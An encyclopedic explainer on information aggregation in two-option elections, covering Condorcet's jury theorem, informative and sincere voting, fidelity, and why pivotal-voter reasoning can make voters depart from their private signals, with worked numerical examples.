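# Elections with a hidden state and private signals: when strategic voting selects the better option

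## The setting: an unseen state, private signals and two options

Information aggregation in elections is a topic in game theory and political economy. It concerns votes between two options where the better one depends on a fact that nobody can observe at the time, and each voter has a little private evidence about that fact. The main question is whether counting the votes pools this evidence, so that the election picks the option voters would have chosen had they known the fact. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, gave an optimistic answer for people who simply vote as their own evidence suggests. Since the 1990s economists have studied voters who also consider how others are voting, and for them the answer depends heavily on the details.

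*Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (Schoenebeck and Tao, 2021) uses a hiring vote in a university department as its main example. The members will vote to accept or reject a candidate. They have all read the same CV, but each member interviews the candidate alone and forms a good or bad impression, which is the private signal. The unseen state is whether the candidate is good, which will become clear only years later. Some members want the hire regardless, perhaps because it strengthens their own field. Others oppose it regardless, and the rest want the candidate only if the candidate is good.

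### States, signals and voters

The unseen fact, called the state, has two possible values, H and L, which in the department stand for high and low quality. The options are A (accept), which is better in state H, and R (reject), which is better in state L. Before the interviews, the members share a prior probability that the state is H, based on the CV.

Each voter then receives a private signal, h or l. An h is more likely in state H than in state L, so it is evidence for H. The signals are independent given the state. For example, among candidates of equal quality, one member's good impression doesn't make another's more likely. When the quality is unknown, the impressions are correlated, because one member's good impression makes high quality more likely, which in turn makes other good impressions more likely.

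These assumptions allow h to be the more common signal in both states. For example, a charming candidate might leave a good impression on 80% of interviewers if able and on 60% if not. A good impression is still weak evidence of ability, but most interviewers will be misled if the candidate is poor. Such signals are called biased, and they cause much of the difficulty in the theory.

Option A wins if its share of the votes reaches a threshold. A simple majority requires more than half, a committee may require 60%, and many juries require a unanimous vote.

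A contingent voter prefers A in state H and R in state L. A predetermined voter prefers the same option in both states, and is called friendly if that option is A and unfriendly if it is R. *The Art of Two-Round Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) sets a voter's payoff to 1 if the option she prefers in the actual state wins, and 0 otherwise.

Richer payoffs can show how bad each mistake is for a voter. In a pandemic example, *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2023) gives contingent voters a payoff of 3 if a restrictive policy passes when the virus is dangerous and 1 if it fails. When the virus is mild, they get 2 if the policy passes and 8 if it fails. A needless restriction therefore lowers such a voter's payoff by 6 and a missed one lowers it by 2, so she wants the policy only if she puts the probability of danger above 3/4. Two contingent voters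 with identical evidence can thus prefer different options because one minds a wrong acceptance more than the other does.

Everyone knows the prior, the probability of each signal in each state and the mix of voter types, and only the signals are private. Schoenebeck and Tao defend the assumption that voters know the mix in the case of a department, where everyone can count the theorists and the hardware people, but concede that it may fail elsewhere. In the basic model, voters also have no discussion between the interviews and the vote, perhaps because there is no time, the procedure forbids it or it would be awkward. The basic model has only two states, but Schoenebeck and Tao extend their results to the case where quality runs, for example, from 1 to 10 and contingent voters switch from R to A at different points on the scale.

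### Strategies and equilibrium

A strategy gives the probability of voting A after each signal, usually written as a pair with the probability after l first and the probability after h second. A voter who plays (0, 1) votes R after l and A after h, which is called informative voting. A voter who plays (1, 1) ignores her signal and always votes A. Voters can also randomize. For example, a voter who plays (0.5, 1) votes A after h and tosses a coin after l. If the probability of h in state H is 0.8, she votes A in that state with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

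An extra vote for A never makes A less likely to win, so a friendly voter loses nothing by playing (1, 1), and an unfriendly voter loses nothing by playing (0, 0). The theory is therefore mostly about contingent voters.

A voter compares strategies by her expected payoff before the signals arrive, averaged over the states, her own signal and everyone else's. A set of strategies, one for each voter, is a Nash equilibrium if no voter can raise her expected payoff by switching to a different pair of probabilities while the other voters' strategies stay fixed.

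Nash equilibrium is a weak test because it considers only departures by one voter at a time. Suppose three contingent voters all play (1, 1) under simple majority, so that A wins in both state H and state L. If any one of them switched to voting R, A would still win by two votes to one. Nobody gains by departing, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though all three voters may know that it is a poor way to decide. For voters who can act together, theorists use strong equilibrium, which also rules out gains for groups that depart jointly.

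### The informed majority decision

An election's result can be judged against the informed majority decision, which is the option that the required majority would choose if everyone knew the state. Take the pandemic example, with 20 voters, of whom 4 are friendly, 6 unfriendly and 10 contingent, and a rule that A needs 12 votes. In state H, the 14 friendly and contingent voters want A, so the informed majority decision is A. In state L, only the 4 friendly voters want A, so the informed majority decision is R. With 12 friendly voters or 9 unfriendly ones, the decision would be the same in both states, and theorists usually exclude such electorates.

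Fidelity is the probability that the election yields the informed majority decision. Where that decision is A in state H and R in state L,

fidelity = (prior of H) × (chance that A wins in H) + (prior of L) × (chance that R wins in L).

An election that A always wins has fidelity equal to the prior probability of H, which is 0.5 if the two states are equally likely. Information aggregation means that fidelity approaches 1 as the electorate grows.

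Economists also call this full information equivalence, a term from Feddersen and Pesendorfer's *Voting Behavior and Information Aggregation in Elections With Private Information* (1997). Their benchmark is slightly different, because they ask whether the winner would change if all the private information became common knowledge. In a committee of three, the pooled signals may still point to the wrong state. In a very large electorate, with signals that are independent given the state, the pooled signals practically reveal the state, so the two benchmarks agree.

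Reaching the informed majority decision is different from finding the true state. Han and colleagues chose the word "fidelity" in 2023 to distinguish this standard from "accuracy", which usually means the probability of identifying the true state. Suppose most members of a department would hire a candidate regardless of quality. If they hire a poor candidate by simple majority, they have reached the informed majority decision, but the vote reveals nothing about the candidate's quality. The informed majority decision also depends on the election's threshold. If 11 of 20 fully informed voters would want A and the rule requires 12, the informed majority decision is R. Fidelity therefore measures how well an election does by its own rule, so high fidelity doesn't show that the rule is good.

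This standard answers an old objection to applying jury mathematics to politics. Duncan Black, the economist whose 1958 book revived interest in Condorcet's work, dismissed the idea that elections have an independent standard of correctness. Miller (1996), in *Information, Individual Errors, and Collective Performance*, replied that "correct" can be relative to the voter. Each voter has an option she would choose if completely informed, and the correct outcome is the option that more voters would choose on that basis. This view requires only that some people's preferences depend on some fact, not that one option be right for everybody.

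### Condorcet's jury theorem

In Condorcet's simpler case, an odd number of voters choose by majority vote between two options, exactly one of which is correct. Each voter picks the correct option with the same probability, called competence, independently of the others. Condorcet showed that if competence exceeds one half, the probability of a correct majority rises with each pair of voters added and approaches 1.

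*Marquis de Condorcet's Jury Theorem and Democracy* (Siscoe, 2022) works through the case of three voters with competence 0.6. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two can be right in three ways, each with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.216 + 3 × 0.144 = 0.648. The same kind of count gives about 0.75 for 11 voters and 0.98 for 101, so a majority of about a hundred voters is very reliable even though each voter is not much better than a coin toss.

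Fidelity rises with each pair of added voters because the pair is more likely to correct a wrong majority than to overturn a right one. Two new voters can change the outcome only when the existing majority leads by one vote. In that case all the votes but one cancel out, so the majority is right with the competence of a single voter, 0.6. The new voters correct a wrong majority if both are right, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144, and overturn a right one if both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096. Starting from one voter, the gain is 0.144 − 0.096 = 0.048, which raises fidelity from 0.6 to 0.648. Larger groups gain less from each pair because a one-vote margin is rarer. Fidelity approaches 1 by the law of large numbers, since the share of correct votes settles near 0.6, which is more than half.

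*Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) states the jury theorem for competence both above and below one half. Below one half, the probability of a correct majority falls towards 0 as the number of voters grows. At competence 0.4, it is about 0.35 with 3 voters, 0.25 with 11 and 0.02 with 101. At exactly one half, the number of voters makes no difference.

Philosophers have used the theorem to defend democracy, and critics have attacked its assumptions. Grofman and colleagues list five: independent votes, equal competence, simple majority, two options of which one is correct, and even prior odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) presents independence as the weak point, since voters who see the same witness or read the same report tend to be wrong together. A common fix is to require only that votes be independent given the state.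 This requires a stronger competence assumption, because competence must then exceed one half in each state separately. A juror must be right more often than wrong when the defendant is guilty and also when the defendant is innocent.

The theory of strategic voting keeps the two options and, for most of its results, independence given the state, but drops most of the other assumptions. Signals may mislead most voters in one state. Friendly and unfriendly voters may have opposite preferences, so no option is correct for everyone. The prior may favour one state, and the threshold may be anything up to unanimity.

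Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, pointed out that most proofs of the theorem also assume sincere voting, without listing it as an assumption. A sincere voter picks the option that looks better on her own evidence, as if she were deciding alone. In their model, sincere voting by all is not a Nash equilibrium, even when everybody wants the same thing. When voters choose their strategies, a theorem can no longer take their competence as a fixed number, because a voter's chance of backing the right option depends on both her signal and how she decides to use it.

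### Two running examples

Two small electorates illustrate these points. In both, the states H and L are equally likely beforehand, the number of voters is odd and a simple majority decides. Every voter is contingent and earns 1 if the right option wins (A in H, R in L) and 0 otherwise, so each voter's expected payoff equals the fidelity of the election. Since all voters want the right option to win, opposed interests cannot be the cause of a wrong result.

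In Example 1, the chance of signal h is 0.9 in state H and 0.4 in state L. Most voters therefore get the correct signal in both states, since 90% see h in H and 60% see l in L. In Example 2, the chances are 0.8 and 0.6. These are the biased signals of the charming candidate. Most voters see h in both states, so 60% of voters are misled in state L.

Bayes' rule turns a signal into a belief. The probability of H after h is

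After seeing signal h, a voter assigns state H the probability (prior of H × chance of h in H) ÷ (prior of H × chance of h in H + prior of L × chance of h in L).

In Example 1 this is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.20), or about 0.69. After l, the same calculation using the chances of l gives 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.30), or about 0.14.

| | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of h in state H | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Chance of h in state L | 0.4 | 0.6 |
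| Probability of H after h | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Probability of H after l | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| One h multiplies the odds of H by | 2.25 | 1.33 |
| One l multiplies the odds of H by | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| Chance that one voter alone decides rightly | 0.75 | 0.6 |

The two rows about odds are the easiest form of the rule to use with several signals. The odds of H are the probability of H divided by the probability of L, and they start at 1 here. Each h multiplies the odds by the chance of h in H divided by the chance of h in L, and each l does the same with the chances of l. These factors can be multiplied together because the signals are independent given the state. In Example 1, two h signals and one l give 2.25 × 2.25 × 0.167, or about 0.84, so L is slightly more likely than H despite the two-to-one count. In Example 2, the same three signals give about 0.89, so L is again more likely. A single l outweighs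 two h signals in both examples because l is rare in state H.

By the same multiplication, the signals in a large group favour H only when more than about 69% of them are h in Example 1, or about 71% in Example 2. An observer who saw all 101 voters' signals in an electorate like Example 2, and accepted only when more than about 71% were h, would pick the right option about 99 times in 100.

The last row of the table can mislead. In Example 2, a lone voter who follows her signal is right with probability 0.6, which is an average of 0.8 in state H and 0.4 in state L. In Condorcet's setting, a majority vote among 101 voters with the same competence of 0.6 is right with probability 0.98. In Example 2, however, competence is below one half in state L, so a large electorate that votes by its signals under majority rule is almost certain to accept the wrong candidate in that state.

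## Voting by one's signal and voting as if alone

In Example 2, two voting rules lead a large electorate to accept in both states. The rules are easy to confuse because they produce the same votes in simple cases.

Informative voting, the strategy (0, 1), uses neither the prior nor the payoffs. An informative voter will vote R after one bad interview even if the CV had made them nearly sure that the candidate is good.

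A sincere voter takes both into account. After her signal she works out the expected payoff of each option and votes for the one with the larger. For option A this is

(probability of H after the signal) × (payoff if A wins in H) + (probability of L after the signal) × (payoff if A wins in L),

and likewise for R. For a contingent voter the comparison comes down to a cut-off. She votes A if her probability of H is above

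(cost of a wrong acceptance) ÷ (cost of a wrong acceptance + cost of a missed one),

where each cost is the payoff she loses when the wrong option wins. In the pandemic example the costs are 6 and 2, which gives the cut-off of 3/4. With payoffs of 1 and 0 the cut-off is one half. Neither rule takes account of how the others vote, so neither need be an equilibrium.

In Example 2 with equal priors, the probability of H is 0.57 after h and 0.33 after l. Only the first is above one half, so the sincere vote and the informative vote coincide. If the prior of H is 0.7 instead, the odds of H start at 7 to 3, or 2.33. A signal l halves them to 1.17, which is a probability of 0.54, and a signal h raises the probability to 0.76. A sincere voter then votes A after either signal, while an informative voter still votes R after l.

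The two rules agree only when the prior is weak enough for a single signal to overturn it. The prior of H must be between 0.43 and 0.67 in Example 2, and between 0.31 and 0.86 in Example 1, where l is much stronger evidence.

### The excess expected vote share

To judge either rule, or any other strategy, it is enough to calculate the expected vote shares in each state. Signals are independent given the state, so votes are too. In a large electorate, the share of votes for A is therefore close to its expected value, which is the probability of voting A in that state, averaged over voters. If, in each state, the right option's expected share exceeds the share it needs to win, it almost always wins.

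Han and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting*, call this surplus the excess expected vote share:

excess in state H = (expected share of A in H) − (threshold)

excess in state L = (expected share of R in L) − (1 − threshold)

Fidelity near 1 requires the right result in both states, so whether an election reaches it depends on the smaller of the two excesses. If everybody always votes A under simple majority, the excess is +0.5 in state H and −0.5 in state L, and the large surplus in H does not make up for the wrong result in L.

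When all voters play the same strategy, the expected shares don't depend on the number of voters. Han and colleagues show that fidelity then approaches 1 as the electorate grows if the smaller excess is positive. If it is zero or negative, fidelity stays below 1 by some fixed amount, however large the electorate. An excess of zero is not enough because the vote then lands on either side of the threshold about equally often.

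The proof of the positive half uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent quantities. With N voters, the chance that an option's share falls short of its expected value by f or more is at most exp(−2f²N). At competence 0.6, a wrong majority requires a shortfall of at least 0.1. With 101 voters, the bound on its probability is therefore 0.13, well above the actual chance of about 0.02. With 1,001 voters, the bound is about two in a billion.

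### Why the borderline is one over the square root of N

Voters may also play different strategies in electorates of different sizes, so the excess can shrink as the electorate grows. How fast it may shrink depends on the random noise in the count. A single vote has a variance of at most 1/4, so N independent votes have a standard deviation of at most √N ÷ 2. That is at most 1 ÷ (2√N) of the electorate, or five percentage points for 100 voters, half a point for 10,000, and a twentieth of a point for a million.

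If the excess is exactly 1 ÷ √N, the expected share is about two standard deviations on the right side of the threshold whatever N is, and fidelity, the probability that the right option wins, stays at about 0.98. Under simple majority, this holds for 100 voters with competence 0.6, 10,000 with competence 0.51, and a million with competence 0.501, because the loss of competence offsets the gain from more voters.

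Fidelity approaches 1 only if the excess multiplied by √N grows without limit. The excess itself can shrink, for example from 0.1 with 1,000 voters to 0.01 with a million, where it still equals 20 standard deviations. Han and colleagues show that fidelity does not approach 1 if the product stays bounded or keeps turning negative as N grows. Their proof for the bounded case uses the Berry–Esseen theorem, which limits how far the distribution of a sum of independent quantities can be from the normal curve.

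That last result requires the variance of the vote count to grow in proportion to N. Otherwise a tiny excess can be enough. With 500,000 voters who always vote A, 500,000 who always vote R, and 101 who each vote for the right option with probability 0.6, the excess is about ten votes in a million, far below 1 ÷ √N, but the right option wins with probability 0.98. The fixed votes cancel, so the majority of the 101 decides the election. Han and colleagues consider such cases rare, and they can't arise when a fixed fraction of the electorate votes informatively on noisy signals.

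The classical jury theorem has the same borderline. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, state it in terms of average competence, which may fall towards one half as the jury grows, provided its excess over one half shrinks more slowly than 1/√N. They credit the result to a 1998 paper by Berend and Paroush. Voters needn't be equally competent, since the condition depends only on the average. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) gives the usual form, that with independent voters accuracy approaches 1 whenever mean competence exceeds 0.5, though results for small electorates are more delicate.

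Groups of three voters with the same average competence can differ in how often the majority is right. If each voter has competence 0.7, the majority is right with probability 0.784. If two are infallible and the third is right one time in ten, the average is still 0.7, but the majority is always right. Arrhenius and Markström warn against reading this as a benefit of diversity. The two infallible members already form a majority, and the third only lowers the average.

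### When informative voting succeeds

If everybody votes informatively, A's expected vote share is the chance of signal h. The excess is therefore the chance of h minus the threshold in state H, and the threshold minus the chance of h in state L. Both are positive exactly when the threshold lies strictly between the chances of h in the two states, whatever the prior and the payoffs.

Under simple majority, Example 1 passes because the threshold, 0.5, lies between its chances of h, 0.4 and 0.9. Example 2 fails because 0.5 is below both of its chances of h, 0.6 and 0.8. The smaller excess is +0.1 in Example 1 and −0.1 in Example 2. The table gives the fidelity of informative voting with equal priors.

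| Number of voters | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| 11 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 101 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| 1,001 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

In Example 2, adding a few voters helps slightly, because it raises the chance of choosing the better option in state H by more than it lowers that chance in state L. The best size is five voters. Each pair added beyond that lowers the overall chance, and a very large electorate does no better than a coin toss.

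A different threshold would make informative voting work here. If A needed 70% of the votes, the excess in Example 2 would be +0.1 in both states, and 101 informative voters would do about as well as an observer who saw all their signals. But choosing the right threshold requires knowing roughly how common h is in each state. If h had frequency 0.65 in state H and 0.2 in state L, for example, A would usually lose under a 70% rule even in state H. Unanimity fails for any noisy signal, since even in state H somebody in a large group will see l.

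### An electorate with friendly and unfriendly voters

Han and colleagues work through an example in which the voters disagree. Friendly, unfriendly and contingent voters are in the ratio 2:3:5, and A needs 60% of the votes to win. The prior probability of H is 0.4, and the payoffs are the same as in the pandemic example. The friendly voters always vote A, the unfriendly ones always vote R, and the contingent ones vote informatively.

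The friendly voters make up 20% of the electorate, so A needs another 40% from the contingent voters, who make up half. At least 80% of the contingent voters must therefore vote A. Informative voting succeeds if the chance of h is above 0.8 in state H and below 0.8 in state L. In general, the share of contingent voters A needs is (threshold − friendly share) ÷ (contingent share).

In state L the chance of h is 0.2, so the expected share of R is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7. R needs 0.4, so the excess is 0.3 and R wins almost every time in a large electorate. In state H the result depends on the chance of h. If it is 0.9, the expected share of A is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65. A needs 0.6, so the excess is 0.05 and fidelity approaches 1 as the electorate grows. If the chance of h is 0.75, the expected share of A is 0.575, the excess is −0.025, and A loses almost every time in a large electorate.

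In that second electorate, three quarters of voters see h in state H and four fifths see l in state L. Most voters get the correct signal in either state, so the signals are unbiased. Informative voting still fails because, given the threshold and the unfriendly voters, 75% is too small a share for the better option to win in state H.

The contingent voters can do better with the same signals. Han and colleagues have them play (0.48, 0.96), voting A with probability 0.48 after l and 0.96 after h. In state H, each then votes A with probability 0.75 × 0.96 + 0.25 × 0.48 = 0.84, which is above 0.8. In state L, the probability is 0.2 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.48 = 0.576, well below 0.8.

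| Contingent voters' strategy | Chance of h in state H | Excess in H | Excess in L | Fidelity, 20 voters | Fidelity, 1,000 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| (0, 1) | 0.75 | −0.025 | 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| (0.48, 0.96) | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.112 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

With 20 voters, the adjusted strategy hardly improves fidelity, because its excess in state H is only 0.02 and the noise in such a small vote is several times that. With 1,000 voters, it raises fidelity from 0.6, which the group would get by always rejecting, to nearly 1.

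### The five forms of sincere voting

A sincere voter compares two beliefs, the probability of H after l and the larger one after h, with her cut-off. That leaves five possible strategies:

- (0, 0), always R, if both beliefs are below the cut-off.
- (0, any), R after l and either vote after h, if the belief after h equals the cut-off exactly.
- (0, 1), informative voting, if the cut-off lies between the two beliefs.
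- (any, 1), either vote after l and A after h, if the belief after l equals the cut-off exactly.
- (1, 1), always A, if both beliefs are above the cut-off.

She never votes A after l and R after h, because h always makes H more likely than l does.

One of the two cases with a tie arises in the 2:3:5 electorate. When the chance of h is 0.9 in state H and 0.2 in the other state, a contingent voter who sees h puts the probability of H at 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75, which is exactly her cut-off. A sincere voter is then indifferent after h, and the right option wins reliably only if such voters vote A after h more than eight times in nine. When the chance of h in state H is 0.75 instead, her belief after h is 0.71, so she votes R whatever she sees. In that case informative voting fails because too few voters see h for A to clear the hurdle, while sincere voting fails because contingent voters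 ignore their signals.

Han and colleagues vary only the payoffs to isolate their effect. All voters are contingent and identical, the priors are equal, and each signal is correct with probability 0.8 in both states, so the probability of H is 0.8 after h and 0.2 after l.

| Payoff: A in H | A in L | R in H | R in L | Cut-off | Sincere strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | (0, 1) |
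| 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.17 | (1, 1) |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 | (any, 1) |

With payoffs of 1 and 0, sincere voting is informative voting, and it succeeds for any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8.

When accepting in state H is worth 5, a voter who has seen l expects 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 from A and 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 from R. She votes A, as does everyone else, so A wins in both states. Fidelity stays at 0.5, although a simple majority of the signals would identify the state almost perfectly. Each voter is right that A is the better bet given only her own signal, but because they all vote A whatever their signals, the vote count reflects none of their combined evidence.

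When accepting in state H is worth 4, both options are worth 1.6 after signal l, so a sincere voter may vote either way. Let b be the probability that she votes A after l. The expected share of A is then 0.8 + 0.2b in state H and 0.2 + 0.8b in state L, and the threshold must lie between these shares for the better option to win in both states. Under simple majority this requires b below 0.375, so voters who flip a fair coin when indifferent will accept in both states. With a 90% threshold, b must lie between 0.5 and 0.875, and a fair coin puts it exactly at the lower limit. Sincere voting gives an indifferent voter no reason to choose a b in the required range, because every value is equally good to her.

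Sincere voters ignore their signals and always accept when the harm of a missed acceptance, divided by the harm of a wrong one, exceeds the odds of L after l. Those odds are 4 to 1 here. Weaker signals lower the odds, which makes this failure easier. *The Art of Two-Round Voting*, by Han and colleagues, uses signals where h has probability 0.9 in state H and 0.7 in state L. The odds of L after l are then only 3 to 1, so every sincere voter accepts regardless of the signal if a missed acceptance is more than three times as bad as a wrong one.

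Differences among the voters can help. In Example 2 with equal priors, where informative voting fails, suppose that 30% of the contingent voters have a cut-off of 3/4 and the rest have a cut-off of 1/2. The cautious 30% always vote R, since even signal h raises their probability of H only to 0.57. The others follow their signals. The expected share of A is then 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 in state H and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 in state L, so the right option wins in both. Sincere voting works here for any cautious share between about 17% and 37%. The cautious voters correct the others' bias toward A by luck, since they aren't trying to do so.

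### Voting in proportion to belief

Han and colleagues also consider a rule under which a voter votes for A with a probability equal to her belief in H. In Example 2 with equal priors, this gives the strategy (0.33, 0.57). The expected share of A is 0.524 in state H and 0.476 in state L, so the rule passes the test, while informative and sincere voting both fail it in this example.

If each voter chooses A with probability equal to their belief in H, then with equal priors and simple majority, A's expected share is above one half in H and below one half in the other state. This holds for any informative signal, biased or not. A voter's belief in H, averaged over both states and all signals, equals the prior, so A's expected shares in the two states average one half, and the share is higher in H.

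However, the excess is only 0.024, about half the standard deviation of the vote share in an electorate of 101. Fidelity with 101 voters is only about 0.68, and reaching 0.99 takes roughly 2,400. The rule also depends heavily on the prior. In Example 2 it works only when the prior on H is between about 0.48 and 0.52, because outside that range the expected share of A is on the same side of one half in both states.

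## Why a voter should ask when her vote decides the result

Informative and sincere voters ignore how others vote. Austen-Smith and Banks argue in four steps that this can be a mistake under simple majority rule with an odd number of voters.

1. A single vote changes the result only if the other votes are tied. Otherwise the same option wins whatever she does.
2. Voting A and voting R therefore give her different payoffs only at a tie, so she should choose the vote that would be better if the others were tied.
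3. If the others vote informatively, a tie means that half of them saw h and half saw l. An even split of signals is usually likelier in one state than in the other, so it is evidence about the state.
4. She should combine that evidence with her own signal. If the tie outweighs the signal, she does better by voting against her signal, and informative voting by everybody is not a Nash equilibrium.

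The voter never finds out whether the others are tied, and she doesn't need to think a tie is likely. Similarly, someone choosing a fire extinguisher picks the one that would work best in a fire, even if she doesn't expect a fire.

### Example 1 with three voters and with eleven

In Example 1, a voter sees h with probability 0.9 in state H and 0.4 in state L. Suppose there are three voters and two of them vote informatively. Those two tie when one sees h and the other l, which has probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 in state H and 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 in state L. A tie therefore multiplies the odds of H by 0.18 ÷ 0.48 = 0.375. If the third voter has seen h, her signal multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.4 = 2.25. The product is about 0.84, so L is slightly more likely than H, and she should vote R despite her good impression of the candidate. She should also vote R if she has seen l.

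If all three vote informatively, fidelity is 0.81. If the third voter switches to always voting R, fidelity rises to 0.825. All three have the same payoffs, so her switch benefits them equally.

With ten other voters, a tie contains five such pairs. Each pair multiplies the odds of H by 0.375, so the five together bring the odds to 0.0074, and her own h raises them only to about 0.02. An even split among ten voters is very rare when nine voters in ten see h but fairly common when four in ten do.

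| Number of voters | Chance that the others tie in H | Chance that the others tie in L | Odds of H, given a tie and an h | Gain in fidelity if one voter always votes R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.047 |
| 11 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.039 |
| 101 | almost 0 | 0.01 | almost 0 | 0.002 |

The calculation assumes that the others vote informatively, so it shows only that informative voting by everyone is unstable. It doesn't imply that everyone should vote R. If all three voters did, R would always win and fidelity would fall to 0.5. In the equilibria that replace informative voting, some voters vote against their signals, either always or some of the time.

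### The general condition

Laslier and Weibull (2006), in *Commitee decisions*, give the condition for any threshold. Suppose A needs k votes out of n. A voter is pivotal when exactly k − 1 of the others vote A. If they vote informatively and she has seen h, she should reason as if she knew of k signals h and n − k signals l. The odds of H are then

(prior odds of H) × (chance of h in H ÷ chance of h in L)^k × (chance of l in H ÷ chance of l in L)^(n − k).

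If she has seen l, the exponents are k − 1 and n − k + 1. She compares the resulting odds with her cut-off, which is her loss from a wrong acceptance divided by her loss from a missed one. Informative voting is a Nash equilibrium exactly when every voter's cut-off is at most the odds after h and at least the odds after l.

In Example 1 with 11 voters and simple majority, a voter should vote A after h only if she thinks a missed acceptance is at least 60 times as bad as a wrong one. A voter with such payoffs would ignore her signal if she were deciding alone. With seven or more voters, a voter who would follow her signal when deciding alone should not follow it in a committee where the others vote informatively.

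The difficulty disappears when h is as likely in state H as l is in state L, say 0.8 each. One h and one l then cancel exactly, so a tie is no evidence either way and the voter has only her own signal to go on. Informative voting is then an equilibrium under simple majority for any odd number of voters, as long as each would follow her signal if she were deciding alone. But if the chance of l in state L is 0.79 instead of 0.8, each tied pair multiplies the odds of H by 0.964, and with 75 or more voters the tied pairs together outweigh an h signal. Laslier and Weibull prove that any difference between the two chances has this effect in a large enough electorate.

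Changing the voting threshold can also remove the conflict. When all voters have the same payoffs and prior, informative voting is an equilibrium under a given threshold if and only if that threshold makes the best use of the signals, a result that Laslier and Weibull credit to Austen-Smith and Banks. For 11 voters in Example 1, the best rule requires eight votes for A. If the others vote informatively, a pivotal voter can infer that seven of the other ten saw h. The odds of H are then about 3 if she saw h and about 0.23 if she saw l, so she should follow her signal. Fidelity is 0.98, compared with 0.88 for informative voting under simple majority.

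Even under the best rule, voters who weigh the two mistakes differently may vote against their signals. Laslier and Weibull give a committee of three in which h has probability 0.7 in state H and 0.2 in state L. Two members mind both mistakes equally, and the third thinks a missed acceptance is 2.05 times as bad as a wrong one. Simple majority is the best threshold for the three together, but the third member should vote A even after l. A tie between the other two is evidence for H, and combined with her l it gives odds of H of 0.492, just above her cut-off of 0.488.

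### Does the reasoning bind when ties are very rare?

In Example 1 with 1,001 informative voters, the chance that the other 1,000 tie is about 3 in 100 billion in state L and far smaller in state H. A voter who cares only about the result should still plan for a tie, because her vote changes the result only then. The small probability reduces how much she gains from the better vote, but it doesn't change which vote is better.

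The gain from voting strategically is tiny. With 101 voters, a voter who abandons her h signal raises fidelity by 0.002, and with 1,001 by about 7 parts in a trillion. Almost any other motive is stronger. Laslier and Weibull add a small payoff for voting sincerely, and show that however small it is, sincere voting becomes the only Nash equilibrium once the committee is large enough. The payoff might come from conscience or from reputation, since some central banks publish how each board member voted and the public can later judge who was right. In their committee of three, where the two kinds of mistake carry losses of 2.05 and 1 for the third member, a sincerity payoff of 0.002 is enough. The required payoff is about 0.03 for committees of 5 to 17 and shrinks as committees grow larger.

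The voting procedure can also give voters a reason to follow their signals. Laslier and Weibull (2013), in *An Incentive‐Compatible Condorcet Jury Theorem*, study a slightly randomised majority rule. In the simplest version, the majority usually decides, but with a small probability one ballot drawn at random decides instead. A voter whose ballot is drawn decides alone, so in that case she should follow her signal. This incentive can survive even if the probability of a draw shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows, because the chance of a tie shrinks faster. Damiano, Li and Suen (2011), in *Sincere Voting in Large Elections*, find a similar effect with recounts. If a narrow margin triggers a costly recount, a vote also matters when the count is right at the trigger. In a large election, the wish to avoid the recount can become the main consideration and lead voters to follow their signals.

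Sincere voting is not always worth restoring, though. Laslier and Weibull assume that most voters get the correct signal in each state, as in Example 1. In Example 2 most voters see h in both states, so a taste for sincerity would lead a large electorate to accept every candidate. Those voters would be better off if they considered the case in which their vote breaks a tie.

### What the voter has to know

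Laslier and Weibull point out that a voter can test whether informative voting is an equilibrium without knowing anybody else's payoffs or prior. She only has to assume that the others vote according to their signals, for whatever reason.

What a voter can infer from a tie depends on how the others vote. If 50 friendly voters always vote A and 50 unfriendly voters always vote R, the one remaining voter is pivotal every time. The tie then doesn't depend on anyone's signal, so she should follow her own.

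She must also know how common each signal is in each state, and small doubts about this can have large effects. Suppose the voters in Example 1 allow a 1% chance that the signals are of another kind, with h at 0.55 in state H and 0.2 in state L. With 1,001 informative voters, an even split is much more likely with a 55% chance of h than with a 40% chance. A tie therefore points to the unlikely kind of signal, and so to state H, at odds of nearly 50,000 to 1. Without the 1% doubt, a tie would have pointed overwhelmingly to L.

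Mandler (2012), in *The fragility of information aggregation in large elections*, shows that even slight doubt about how common the signals are can lead a large electorate to elect, with probability near 1, the candidate who is less likely to be the right one given the signals. Yang (2024), in *Partisan Voting under Uncertainty*, studies party supporters who are unsure how precise their information is and who vote for their own party whenever a belief they can justify supports doing so. Thinking about ties widens the range of beliefs they can justify, and in large elections they all vote for their party.

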